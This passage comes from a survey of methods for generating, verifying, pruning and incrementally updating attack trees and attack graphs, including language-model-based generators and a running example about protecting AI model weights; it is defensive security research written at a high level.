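Yang and colleagues tried DefenseWeaver on components from four real cars. In two of them, the route to the door-lock controller ran from the entertainment system through a gateway. But one gateway ran an outdated encryption library, while the other had a newer version and an exposed debugging port. DefenseWeaver suggested a different attack for each, and both worked. Across the four cars, the team confirmed 11 attack paths by carrying them out, and the manufacturers and suppliers fixed the flaws.

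This is much stronger evidence than a model's grades, because a working attack proves that the suggested path is possible. It does not show how reliable the trees are overall, because Yang and colleagues do not report how many suggested paths they tried without success.

They also compared DefenseWeaver with seven security professionals, who each drew trees for the four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation system. The professionals then graded the trees from 1 to 4, without knowing that a language model had written some of them:

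| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual configuration | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36 minutes |

Some of the experts' trees also contained components that did not exist. Thirty-six minutes is a short time to draw a tree by hand, and more time might have narrowed the gap in detail. Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 trees.

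The path search keeps the language model from inventing routes between components, but it also limits attacks to connections listed in the file. If an engineer has left out a maintenance link, no tree will include an attack through it.

### From written specifications

Early in a project there may be no code or detailed configuration, only a written specification. TTool is a toolkit for drawing system designs and verifying them formally, and its extension TTool-AI can use a language model to generate an attack tree from such a specification. De Allende, Sultan and Apvrille (2024), in *From Attack Trees to Attack-Defense Trees with Generative AI & Natural Language Processing*, extended this function to add countermeasures to a tree. They defined measures of correctness and completeness and compared the results with an engineer's trees. The model did better when it was also given data on known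 countermeasures, producing trees about as good as those of an associate-level security engineer.

That standard is useful for a first draft, but it doesn't identify what both the model and a junior engineer would miss. *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models* (2026) also generates trees with countermeasures from prompts and compares several general-purpose models on this task.

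A specification can be as sensitive as the attack tree. Leo and colleagues assume that users trust the company that runs the language model. TTool's documentation explains how to connect a model that runs on the user's own computers, so the design need not leave the organisation.

### Inventions, impossibilities and omissions

In the earlier example of stolen model weights, the attacker could obtain the training role T either by stealing a credential (step a) or by taking over the scheduling server and running a job under T (steps b and c). A language model that drew this tree could make three kinds of mistake:

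- **An invented component.** The tree has the attacker copy the weights from a backup server, but the company has no backup server.
- **An impossible step.** The tree has the attacker log in to the scheduling server from the internet. The server exists, but the firewall blocks all such connections.
- **A missing attack.** The tree shows the stolen credential but leaves out the scheduling server.

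Invented details can be very common in attack graphs written by language models. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to reconstruct four published attacks on cars. They removed the reports of each attack from the models' reference material, hid the make of the car, and told the models to stay consistent with the evidence they received. Even so, 76.9% of the 320 attack graphs contained at least one invented element, with rates from 52.5% to 95.0% depending on the model. This figure includes graphs with only one invention, so most of a graph could still be right. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models can produce the broad plan of an attack, but that the technical details need an expert.

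The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. A lower error rate would still not tell an analyst which branch to distrust. For that, the analyst needs a check that does not rely on the model's judgement, and the available checks catch different things:

| Mistake | Schema check | Executable test | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented component | Catches it if the tree lists its components separately and the program has a full inventory | The test cannot connect, which may look like a successful defence | Catches it, because the system model has no such component |
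| Impossible step | Misses it | Can prove that a step works, but a failed attempt proves little | Catches it if the model includes whatever blocks the step |
| Missing attack | Misses it | Misses it, because the tests come from the tree | Finds it if the model allows it |

A schema check compares the form of the output with a set of rules. It takes little computation, but it usually checks only certain fields. ThreatForest's check requires each threat to refer to known components, yet the raters' most common complaint about the threats was that they mentioned technology absent from the summary. The check may have covered the list of affected components but not the surrounding prose. It also compares the threats only with the summary, so a component that the scanning agent invented would pass.

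A model checker can test an attack from the tree by looking for a run of the system model that contains the same steps. To look for omissions, the analyst can add every attack in the tree to the security property as a permitted exception, as A2G2V does with the attacks it has already found. Any violation the checker still finds is an attack missing from the tree. Someone must first translate each leaf into actions of the model, which is difficult for a vague leaf such as "compromise the build system".

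Omissions are the hardest mistakes to detect because they leave nothing in the tree to inspect. *Attack Trees: A Notion of Missing Attacks* therefore adds a formal description of the system to the attack tree before defining a missing attack. Researchers can also measure omissions by asking a language model to rebuild a known attack graph. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) tests four models this way on seven graphs, giving them less and less background information. The prompts always include the exact number of nodes and links, which nobody would know for a new system.

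### Turning branches into tests

*STAF* (Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns existing attack trees for cars into tests. A language model extracts the threats from a tree and searches a database of automotive security documents and earlier test scripts. If it finds fewer than three relevant documents, it also searches the web. It then writes test scripts in Python and revises them up to four times based on feedback from a reviewing prompt.

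GPT-4.1 wrote nine tests when given only the attack tree. With STAF it wrote 60, or 22 after duplicates were removed, and the average script score rose from 7.17 to 9.11 out of 10. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote more tests with STAF, but none would run because it left plain-English placeholders in the code. The scores are based on only three scripts per setting and rate the scripts, not whether any attack succeeded.

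One of the published scripts, which GPT-4.1 wrote without STAF, can report a pass even if the controller it tests has crashed. The script sends a malformed message to a controller in the car and reports a pass if it gets no answer, on the grounds that the controller may be safely ignoring the message. A crashed controller would not answer either. In a later version, the model also received a description of how the communication protocol behaves, and its script checks that the controller still responds after the attack.

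People often have to finish the scripts, because attack trees rarely contain details such as the message identifiers of a particular car. Automated tests do not cover attacks that require someone to tamper with the hardware. In the weights example, a script could try to reach the scheduling server from outside or read the store under various roles, but it could not test whether an employee would hand over a credential.

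STAF can also write properties for a model checker, for example that nobody starts a diagnostic session without authentication. These properties are useful only to someone who has a model of the car's software to check them against.

### Letting a solver derive the tree

A language model can also help draft a formal description of the system, from which a solver such as MulVAL or a model checker derives the attacks. Every attack then follows from facts and rules that a person can inspect, so correcting a rule corrects every tree that uses it.

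Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) tested this with MulVAL in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*. Ordinary programs convert the output of three scanners into facts. Language models (Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o) helped write the rules in advance, in two layers. General rules describe techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and more specific rules link those techniques to what a scanner can detect on a website. New rules have to reuse an agreed vocabulary where possible, because MulVAL cannot connect two rules that use different names for the same fact. The researchers inspected the web-related rules by hand.

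They ran the system on 54 web-hacking exercises with known solutions. The median time was 24.9 seconds, and MulVAL's reasoning took a median of 2.7 seconds. In every exercise, the graph contained at least one path to the attacker's goal. But on average the graphs included only 53.7% of the types of weakness the solution required, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those weaknesses.

The graphs covered 28 of the 54 exercises completely. The average coverage of 53.7% is equivalent to 29 complete exercises, so the other 26 together contributed the equivalent of one. In almost all of those 26, the solver reached the goal by a route unrelated to the real solution. This happened because the scanners had not reported the right facts or the rules did not connect them to an attack, not because of a fault in MulVAL's logic.

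Other recent work pairs language models with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Researchers usually write the actions in a language called PDDL. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) describes AURORA, which used language models to extract more than 5,500 attack actions from documentation and write them in PDDL. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to generate attack paths in PDDL. A planner normally stops after finding one good plan, so building a complete tree would require repeated searches, as with A2G2V.

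The solver can also be a model checker. In *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026), a language model works within fixed guardrails to write a formal model of an application's protocol. A separate description limits what the attacker can do, and an existing model checker returns the attack traces. These traces are attacks on the formal model, so someone still has to try them on the application to check whether the language model described it correctly.

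The main objection to such methods has long been the effort that formal work takes, but that effort is falling. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. People spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. The two jobs differ in difficulty, and modelling an organisation differs from proving something about a library because an organisation's staff and informal arrangements are not in any source code.

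A drafted rule can also be wrong without changing the tree. In the weights example, the attacker needs both read access to the files (B) and the ability to decrypt them (K). Suppose a language model drafts the rule "W follows from B", omitting K. The solver still finds the correct minimal attacks, {a} and {b, c}, because role T grants both permissions. If the company later moves the decryption key to another role, the real attacks will need an extra step, but the solver will return the same two sets.

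A simple test would expose this mistake early. For each precondition that an expert considers essential, a program can remove every way of meeting it and run the solver again. If the attacker can still obtain the weights, the rule is wrong. A second test, which checks that the solver finds attacks already known to work, would reveal missing rules. Both tests take seconds with a fast solver, but an expert has to supply the expected answers, because a language model that omitted the decryption key from the rule could also omit it from the test.

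## Completeness against readability

A generator can find far more attacks than anyone will read. A2G2V found 150 attack sequences on a testbed with only 12 devices, and ThreatForest writes about 240 steps for a sample application. An analyst can shorten such output without losing any attacks by rearranging it, for example by factoring out common steps. The analyst can also remove attacks, but then it matters which questions the analyst can still answer using the tree.

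### Smaller graphs with the same attacks

Changing how a graph records attacks can make it much smaller. Mell and Harang (2015) note that the most widely used format has nodes for both conditions and exploits. With a separate node for every exploit from one host to another, a graph of 1,000 hosts that can all attack each other needs 999,000 exploit nodes. A format from 2002 has nodes only for conditions, so the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of hosts, but it can need very many links. If each of 50 hosts can attack each of 40 others, the graph needs 2,000 links, whereas routing them all through one extra node would take 90.

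Mell and Harang's own format, which has nodes for conditions and vulnerabilities, reduces both problems. For a working network of 5,968 nodes, it produced a graph with 94% fewer nodes and 64% fewer links than the usual format. This mainly helps programs, since a person might still find the graph much too large. An algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes would finish about 4,600 times faster on the smaller graph.

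### What each cut keeps

| Cut | Questions the tree still answers correctly | Questions it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only minimal attacks | Can the attacker succeed, at what lowest cost, and which fixes stop every attack? | How much damage could an attacker do by going further than necessary? |
| Merge similar machines | Can an attacker get in through this kind of machine, if the merged machines really are alike? | Which machine matters, and how many need fixing? |
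| Drop low-value branches | Which attack is cheapest or likeliest, if the program used the same measure to choose the branches? | Is the system safe once the remaining attacks are blocked? |
| Limit the length of attacks | Is there an attack with at most this many steps? | Is there any attack at all? |
| Restrict to one target and a time limit | How could an attacker reach this target in this time? | What could a slower attacker do, or one with another target? |

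Keeping only minimal attacks is the safest of these reductions. In the earlier example of stolen model weights, it drops the case in which the attacker both steals a credential and takes over the scheduling server. Doing both takes more effort than doing either one, and any defence that stops both individual attacks also stops the combination.

However, the combination may do more damage, and *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) lists maximum damage among the quantities that analysts calculate from attack trees. Minimality also removes steps that only help the attacker avoid detection, such as switching off a camera. To keep these steps, the analyst has to include "without being detected" in the goal at the root.

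### How merging two machines can hide an attack

Large networks contain many nearly identical machines, and merging them can shorten a tree dramatically. Zhang, Ou and Homer, in *Effective Network Vulnerability Assessment through Model Abstraction*, do this before generating the attack graph:

1. Group the machines in each subnet that can reach, and be reached from, exactly the same places.
2. On each machine, merge all the vulnerabilities in the same application into one, and give it the highest of their scores.
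3. Split each group by the kinds of vulnerability its machines have, and keep one machine to represent each smaller group.

In a test on an artificial network of 30 machines in three subnets, this method reduced MulVAL's graph from 217 nodes and 281 links to 47 nodes and 55 links. The researchers checked that every representative path to the attacker's goal was still there.

Zhang and colleagues merge machines mainly because duplicates distort estimates of risk. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of taking over a web server and then a 90% chance of taking over the database behind it. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With five identical web servers, a program that treats them as independent calculates (1 − 0.4⁵) × 0.9 = 0.89. But an attacker who fails against one server will probably fail against its copies, so Zhang and colleagues count the five as one. On the 30-machine network,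 merging reduced the estimated risk of a three-step attack from 0.802 to 0.486.

The lower figure may be too low. The first step of that attack exploits software on users' computers, and Zhang and colleagues describe such flaws as ones that need a user to open a malicious file. Each user therefore gives the attacker a partly separate chance to succeed. If the assumed success rates for the individual exploits are right, the true risk probably lies between the two figures.

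Merging can also remove an attack completely. Suppose two machines, M1 and M2, run the same flawed service and have the same network connections. M1 runs with the training role, which can read and decrypt the model weights, but M2's role can do neither. The full tree is:

- Obtain the weights (SAND)
  - Exploit the flawed service on M1
  - Use M1's role to read the weights

Zhang and colleagues' program compares only connections and vulnerabilities, so it would group the two machines together and keep only the one it processed first. Keeping M2 would remove the only attack, while keeping M1 would preserve the attack, but the analyst may think that both machines hold the role. For real networks, they suggest using package managers to compare installed software, but this would not reveal the difference in roles either.

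The program could instead give the merged machine every fact about both originals. This would keep the attack but can also create false ones. If only M2 had the flaw and only M1 had the role, a program that grouped machines by connections alone would show an attack that neither machine allows.

A safer rule is to merge two machines only if swapping their names would leave every fact in the system model unchanged. Even this rule fails when an attack requires several of the machines. If any two of five identical servers can rebuild a decryption key, merging all five makes one server look sufficient. The program therefore has to record how many machines it merged and how many of them each attack needs.

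Merging can also come after the graph is complete. In *Improving Attack Graph Visualization through Data Reduction and Attack Grouping*, Homer, Varikuti and colleagues trim parts that do not help a user understand the core security problems, and group similar attack steps into single nodes. Zhang and colleagues prefer to merge first because this also corrects the risk estimates. But merging afterwards leaves a full graph to go back to if somebody doubts that two machines are alike.

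### Unlikely branches and hidden levels

Dropping expensive or unlikely attacks can mislead a defender. In the weights example, taking over the scheduling server costs the attacker $4,000, and stealing a credential costs $5,000. A program that drops every attack above $4,500 still shows the cheapest one. If the defender then secures the scheduling server, the tree has no attacks left, but the attacker can still steal a credential for only $1,000 more.

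Unlikely attacks can also add up. If 50 independent attacks each have a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries them all has a 64% chance that at least one works. A program that drops every branch below 5% would leave out all of them.

According to Eze and colleagues, *Advanced attack graph framework for operational technology* (Viticchié, Colletto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that prunes 81–98% of redundant nodes from attack graphs of industrial systems while preserving critical paths. As worded, this is a share of the redundant nodes, so the whole graph may shrink by less. The information a defender loses depends on how the method decides which nodes are redundant and which paths are critical.

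Limiting depth can mean ignoring long attacks or hiding the lower levels of a complete tree. Hiding levels keeps the main goals visible but can conceal what they have in common. In the weights example, the top of the tree is an AND over "read the files" and "decrypt the files". With the lower levels hidden, these look like two separate barriers, although the training role gives an attacker both permissions. A program could avoid this false impression by marking subgoals that depend on the same fact.

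### A tree for an unknown target

Eze and colleagues combine a target with a time limit to produce very small graphs. A place or device v stays in the graph only if

d(start, v) + d(v, target) ≤ Δt

where d is the shortest travel time and Δt is the time since somebody last saw the intruder. They measure the result by the share of the graph that remains:

α = (nodes kept + links kept) / (all nodes + all links)

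They tested the method in three settings:

- **An office building with 11 locations.** Someone saw the intruder in the lobby eight minutes ago. The method keeps 7 nodes and 10 of the 14 links, so α = 17/25 = 0.68. The tree shows a single route to the server room, which takes 6.5 minutes.
- **An industrial site with 42 locations in and around three buildings.** Across five intrusions, α ranges from 0.14 to 0.37. For an intruder heading from the car park to the main data-centre server room, 9 nodes and four routes remain.
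- **A network of 50 smart devices, such as plugs, speakers and cameras.** Eze and colleagues took the 124 links between devices from recorded traffic and turned each into three attack steps, giving 422 nodes and 496 links. Across ten attacks, α averages 0.056.

For the smart devices, they compared the method with simpler ways of reducing the graph:

| What the method keeps | Average α | Attacks in which the target stays in the graph |
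|---|---|---|
| Everything within 4 links of the start | 0.012 | 0 of 10 |
| Everything within 8 links | 0.372 | 8 of 10 |
| Everything within 12 links | 0.768 | 9 of 10 |
| Everything within 16 links | 0.945 | 10 of 10 |
| Everything the attacker can reach in time | 0.81 | 10 of 10 |
| Everything on a route to the target, however slow | 0.95 | 10 of 10 |
| Everything on a route to the target that is fast enough | 0.056 | 10 of 10 |

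Restricting the graph to one target removes only 5% of it, and the time limit alone removes 19%. Almost all the reduction comes from combining the two, so it depends heavily on the timings. The recorded traffic does not show how long attackers take, so Eze and colleagues assigned the timings themselves. They set each limit to the shortest time to the target plus 3 to 12 minutes, depending on the type of attack. They acknowledge that this guarantees that the target stays in the graph.

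The time limits are tight. In one attack, the shortest route takes 30.35 minutes over four device hops, or about 7.6 minutes per hop, and the limit allows six minutes more. A detour through one more typical device would exceed the limit, so the tree leaves out routes that a more patient attacker could use.

In the buildings, the time limit can also exclude the intruder's next target. The method keeps only routes that the intruder could have completed by now, which is right for working out where the intruder could be. But if a guard checks five minutes after the sighting in the lobby, the method rules out the server room as the target, even though the intruder may be only 90 seconds away from it. To anticipate the next move, the defender would have to set the limit some minutes beyond the elapsed time.

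Identifying the target is the least reliable part of the method. It scores each candidate by how well connected it is, how quickly an intruder can reach it, and how valuable the defender says it is. At the industrial site, the intended target ranked first in only one of the five intrusions and in the top three in four. Ranking by value alone did equally well. For the data-centre intrusion, random changes of up to 10% in the values changed the top-ranked target in 42% of trials.

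In the device network, about 90% of devices connect through a central gateway, so the gateway always ranked first. Eze and colleagues therefore supplied the targets for those ten attacks themselves. A tree for the wrong target may include no part of the real attack, and they recommend treating the ranking as a shortlist of possible targets. At the industrial site, generating trees for the three highest-ranked targets would have covered the right one in four out of five intrusions.

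### Checking whether the children cover the goal

An analyst who has a shortened tree and a system model can test each refinement for gaps. *Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) gives every node a starting condition and an end condition, such as "outside the building with both doors locked" and "in Room 2, undetected". The node's goal then stands for the set G of all paths through the model's states from the first condition to the second.

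The node's children also stand for a set of paths, R. OR and SAND have their usual meanings. Under an AND, each child needs its own stretch of the path, and the stretches may overlap but must together cover the whole path. Audinot and colleagues define four checks that compare R with G:

| Check | Condition | What it means | Difficulty for an AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet | R and G overlap | At least one attack fits both the goal and its children | NP-complete |
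| Under-Match | R ⊆ G | Everything the children allow achieves the goal, but they may cover too little | co-NP-complete |
| Over-Match | G ⊆ R | The children cover every attack on the goal, but may allow too much | In co-NP |
| Match | R = G | The children cover the goal exactly | In co-NP |

In one example, an attacker wants to reach a safe in Room 2 without being detected by a camera. The root has two branches, one through a window and one through the doors. If Room 2 also has an open roof window, the tree satisfies Under-Match but not Over-Match, because neither branch covers the roof.

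The branch through the doors has the opposite fault. Its goal applies only when the ordinary window is closed at the start. Its children are "switch off the camera" and "reach Room 2", and the camera subgoal can start in any situation, so the children also allow a path that begins with the window open. The refinement therefore passes Over-Match but fails Under-Match.

Under-Match is enough for someone looking for a vulnerability, since every attack that fits the children is real. A defender needs Over-Match, because countermeasures against every child then cover every attack on the goal. Dropping a branch of an OR preserves Under-Match but can break Over-Match, which makes it risky for defenders. Dropping a child of an AND can instead break Under-Match while preserving Over-Match. For example, if the weights tree loses "decrypt the files", reading the encrypted files appears to be enough.

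An analyst can sometimes repair a mismatch by narrowing the goal. Adding "the roof window is closed" to the root's starting condition would make the two branches match the root again. This shows the reader what the tree leaves out, though it doesn't make the building safer. Similarly, a tree with a time limit should have a root such as "reach the server room within eight minutes".

For OR and SAND nodes, all four checks take polynomial time. AND nodes are harder because a program has to find a suitable stretch of the path for each child, although it can quickly verify that proposed stretches cover the path. These time bounds depend on the number of states and transitions in the model, so state explosion remains a problem even for OR nodes.

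According to Wideł and colleagues, ATSyRA Studio includes the checks. Audinot and colleagues expect hand-drawn trees to pass Meet, because experts usually work from example attacks, but they expect such trees will rarely pass Match at every node. None of the checks can detect an attack that depends on a fact missing from the model.

### How well people understand the result

There is little evidence of how much shortening attack trees helps readers, though shorter trees ought to be easier to understand. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) analysed more than 180 published graphs and trees and found little empirical or comparative research on how effective such diagrams are. It also found no standard way of drawing them, counting more than 75 styles of attack graph and more than 20 of attack tree.

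Some of these styles leave out essential information. In one published graph, an attack on a log-in service requires the attacker both to reach the service and to have an account on the machine they attack from. The drawing has an arrow from each condition but doesn't show whether the attacker needs both or just one, so a reader could misread even a small graph.

Unclear labels can also make an attack tree hard to read. Oliveira and colleagues describe a tree for an attack on an industrial control system in which some nodes name objects ("Database"), others a situation ("Unavailable Network"), and others an event ("power loads not provided"). Even if half the nodes were removed, a reader still would not know what the attacker does to the database.

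None of the studies of generators described so far gave one group of people a complete tree and another a shortened one, then compared what they understood. Instead, security professionals graded DefenseWeaver's trees for qualities such as logic and detail, and the test of COTTAGE counted the nodes in trees that students assembled. To find out whether the time readers save with a shortened tree is worth the attacks they miss, a good test would ask both groups which fixes stop every attack and score their answers against the complete graph.

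### Keeping the full graph and showing part of it

No single short tree suits every reader, because each way of shortening the tree gives wrong answers to different questions. A generator can instead keep the complete graph in a machine-readable form and produce a short tree for each question. Someone responding to a break-in could ask for the routes to one server, while an engineer could ask for every attack that uses a particular role. *An interactive attack graph cascade and reachability display* (2007) describes a step towards this. MIT Lincoln Laboratory considered even simplified attack graphs complex and hard to relate to the physical network, so it built an interactive display that groups the hosts in each subnet by reachability.

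The full graph also makes it safer to act on a short tree. When the defender in the weights example secures the scheduling server, a program can search the full graph again and report that the $5,000 attack is still possible. It could not find that attack if it had kept only the short tree.

The main objection to showing reviewers only part of a tree is that they approve just what they see. A manager who signs off a ten-node tree has not considered the attacks outside it, so whoever chose what to leave out has in effect decided which risks the manager accepts. Mistakes in the hidden branches may also survive for a long time, because nobody reads those branches.

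A tool can partly solve this problem by showing wherever it has removed branches. It could replace them with a node such as "12 more attacks, the cheapest costing $5,000", which the reader can open. Reviewers could also approve a statement that a program has checked against the full graph, for example that no attack in the model costs less than $10,000. They would then be relying on the model and its cost estimates for all the attacks they haven't read.

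Reviewers can check the hidden branches by reading a random sample of them. If 5% of a large number of branches are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong branch. The sample would probably miss a single wrong branch among thousands, as well as any attack that the generator never found.

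## Keeping trees current as training and storage systems change

A generated attack tree describes the system as it was when the program collected facts about it. An office network may look much the same a week later, but a cluster that trains large AI models changes all day. Jobs start and stop, spare machines replace broken ones, and the cluster keeps saving new copies of the weights.

### What changes, and how often

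Most of the published rates come from papers about keeping long training runs going. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of jobs and interruptions on the company's production platform over three months. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Meta tried on about 98,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training. For software flaws, *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026) uses three months of records from public vulnerability databases.

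| Change | Published figure | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Training jobs at ByteDance | 778,135 in three months | About 8,500 |
| Restarts at ByteDance to change a job's code or data | 9,582 in three months | About 105 |
| Failures in a run on 100,000 GPUs (Meta's estimate) | One every 18 minutes | 80 |
| Checkpoints that such a run writes to remote storage | One every 100 steps of about 20 seconds | Up to 43 |
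| Newly published vulnerabilities, June to August 2024 | 9,271 | About 100 |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's state, including its weights, from which training can resume after a failure. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses a run on 504 GPUs, gives the standard formula for the best interval:

T = √(2δM)

where δ is the time that one save takes and M is the average time between failures. In that run M was 56.2 hours, and during one stage the cluster saved every 2.2 hours. If failures came every 18 minutes and a save took equally long, the formula would call for saving about 14 times as often. Larger clusters therefore tend to produce more copies of the weights.

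Some copies of a model's weights are never written to the checkpoint store. In Meta's test, each of 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs across four buildings held a full set of weights. When one group fails, the others carry on, and the recovering group fetches the current weights directly from healthy machines over HTTP. ByteDance's system can back up the training state to other machines in the cluster after every step, with less than 0.9% overhead. A system model that lists only the checkpoint store omits these copies and who can request them.

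In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public access through an API, and customers' own premises (as reported in Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*). A summary of the study by the law firm Hogan Lovells says that one way an attacker could get around the main defences is through extra copies that nobody monitors properly. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

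These sources show where copies can be, but not how often new ones appear. Public data is also hard to find on how often roles change or how often developers add inference sites, where a finished model answers users' requests. Outsiders therefore can't easily estimate how often a developer's attack tree changes.

### Which changes affect the tree

Most of ByteDance's 8,500 jobs a day would probably not change an attack tree. A system model that records every job separately changes whenever a job starts or stops. If the model instead has one fact for each kind of job, such as "training jobs run with role T", a new job changes it only when the job's role, software or connections differ from those of its kind. Similarly, a new checkpoint in store S normally has the same permissions as the rest of S, but a copy in a different store may be accessible to different people.

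The exceptions can be brief. Suppose an engineer starts a debugging job with role T and an open port, and stops it half an hour later. A scan that runs once a day has about a 2% chance of finding it. To include such jobs, the generator needs a message from the cluster's scheduler whenever a job starts.

Another way to keep trees current is to watch traffic. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) presents KuTIE, which builds attack paths from live counts of requests between services, whereas KubeHound works from saved snapshots of a cluster's configuration. Live counts show what the cluster is doing now but, like activity logs, leave out connections that are possible but not yet used.

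### Where the delay comes from

The time between a change and an up-to-date, approved tree has four parts:

delay = collecting facts + deriving attacks + rebuilding the tree + human review

Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging safety and security in complex systems*, timed nearly all the automatic work in SAFT-GT, a toolchain they built for self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration while running. They tested it on a quadcopter drone that can, for example, abandon its mission and fly home.

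SAFT-GT produces attack-fault trees. Someone first draws a fault tree for a hazard, such as the drone injuring a person, and the program attaches attack trees wherever an attack could cause one of the faults. The drone's software had 21 components exchanging data over 43 channels. SAFT-GT found 265 software dependencies on the computer that ran it, and 77 relevant vulnerabilities in a database of about 272,400. The average times over 100 runs were:

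| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the data flows between components | 5 seconds |
| List the software and its dependencies | 274 seconds |
| Find vulnerabilities and build small attack trees from them | 553 seconds |
| Attach the attack trees to one fault tree | 10 to 22 seconds |
| Convert the result and calculate risks with a model checker | 3 to 4 seconds |

The whole process takes about 860 seconds, and the first three steps account for roughly 97% of that. Most of the third step is a text search through the vulnerability database. The largest tree, with 1,845 nodes, took only 22 seconds to assemble.

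Pekaric and colleagues point out that the slow steps need repeating only when the system changes or new vulnerabilities appear. At the rate in Pathak's data, a new vulnerability appears about every 14 minutes, so a program that repeated all the slow steps each time would run almost constantly. Searching only the new record would take about two milliseconds, if search time is proportional to the number of records. The text search found 32 of the 77 vulnerabilities, and it is more likely than exact matching of product names to report false ones.

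Collecting facts takes longer than analysing them in other systems too. With MulVAL, scanning a single host took far longer than analysing a network of 2,000 hosts. In the cloud, according to Pathak, a change typically reaches a security tool's inventory within seconds if the provider sends notifications. Tools that rescan hourly add a median wait of 30 minutes, and those that rescan daily add 12 hours.

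Pathak's prototype avoids this wait by comparing each new vulnerability with the existing machines, and each new machine with the known vulnerabilities, as soon as either arrives. In a test on an invented inventory of machines, this took a median of 0.046 milliseconds from arrival. The prototype finds individual vulnerable machines, not attacks that combine several steps.

People can take far longer than any of these programs. Pathak estimates that an engineer typically needs several business days to write, test and release a rule for detecting a vulnerability that matters only under certain settings. None of the generator studies discussed so far timed people reviewing a changed attack tree. But if a reviewer looks at the tree once a week, a change waits three and a half days on average, about 350 times SAFT-GT's running time.

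### Adding a fact

Deriving attacks often takes only seconds, so deriving them again from scratch after every change may be fast enough. Updating the previous result instead also lets the program report exactly what the change did.

Adding a fact is straightforward with monotone rules like MulVAL's, because the program can continue from its existing list and try only the rules that use something new.

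In the earlier example of stolen model weights, W, the attacker needs read access, B, and decryption, K. The training role T gives both, and the attacker can get T through step a or through steps b and c together. Suppose the company now creates an evaluation role, E, for jobs that test finished models. An attacker can get E through step d, such as taking over an evaluation server. At first, E can only read the files, so the new rules are:

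- E follows from d.
- B follows from E.

The program adds d and E to its list of facts. B is already on the list, so the program records a second way of getting it and stops.

The minimal attacks need a separate update, from B up to the root. The attacker can now get B with {a}, {b, c} or {d}, but K still requires {a} or {b, c}. Combining {d} with either of these gives {a, d} or {b, c, d}, and d is unnecessary in both because {a} and {b, c} already give the attacker B. The minimal attacks on W are therefore still {a} and {b, c}.

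The evaluation jobs fail because they cannot decrypt the files, so an engineer then gives E that permission too. K is already on the list, so the program again only records another way of getting it. But {d} now gives both B and K, so it becomes a minimal attack on W.

A tool that reports only whether an attacker can reach the weights would flag neither change, because W was on the list from the beginning. Comparing minimal attacks reveals the second change but not the first, even though the first left E only one permission away from reaching the weights. A generator could also look for cases like the first by adding permissions that engineers could plausibly grant, much as MulVAL adds hypothetical flaws.

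### Removing a fact

Next, the company makes the training role's credentials useless outside the cluster, so step a no longer gives T. The program cannot simply delete T and everything that depends on it, because steps b and c still work. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, describe a widely used method called delete and rederive:

1. **Delete** every fact that the program derived, directly or indirectly, from what has gone. Here these are T, B, K and W.
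2. **Rederive** the facts that have other support. T follows from b and c, B and K each follow from T or E, and W follows from B and K.

The program deletes four facts and then restores all of them. The only lasting difference is the missing link from a to T. Over the three changes, the attacks develop like this:

| System | Ways to read the files (B) | Ways to decrypt them (K) | Minimal attacks on the weights (W) |
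|---|---|---|---|
| Original | {a}, {b, c} | {a}, {b, c} | {a}, {b, c} |
| E can read the files | {a}, {b, c}, {d} | {a}, {b, c} | {a}, {b, c} |
| E can also decrypt them | {a}, {b, c}, {d} | {a}, {b, c}, {d} | {a}, {b, c}, {d} |
| Step a no longer gives T | {b, c}, {d} | {b, c}, {d} | {b, c}, {d} |

Deleting facts only to restore them wastes time. A simpler method counts the ways of deriving each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero. When the company blocks step a, the count for T falls from two to one, so the program can leave B, K and W unchanged.

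Counting fails when facts support each other in a loop. Take the original system, without role E, and suppose again that the decryption key also unlocks a stored credential for the training role. T then has three sources: step a, steps b and c together, and K. If the company blocks a, b and c, the count for T falls from three to one, because K still supports it. K's only support is T, so both facts stay on the list even though the attacker can get neither. Delete and rederive gives the right answer because it removes both facts first, so neither can be used to rederive the other.

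Hu and colleagues combine the two methods by separately counting support that could form part of a loop and support that could not. As long as a fact has some support that could not be part of a loop, the program can keep it without further checks.

### How much time updating saves

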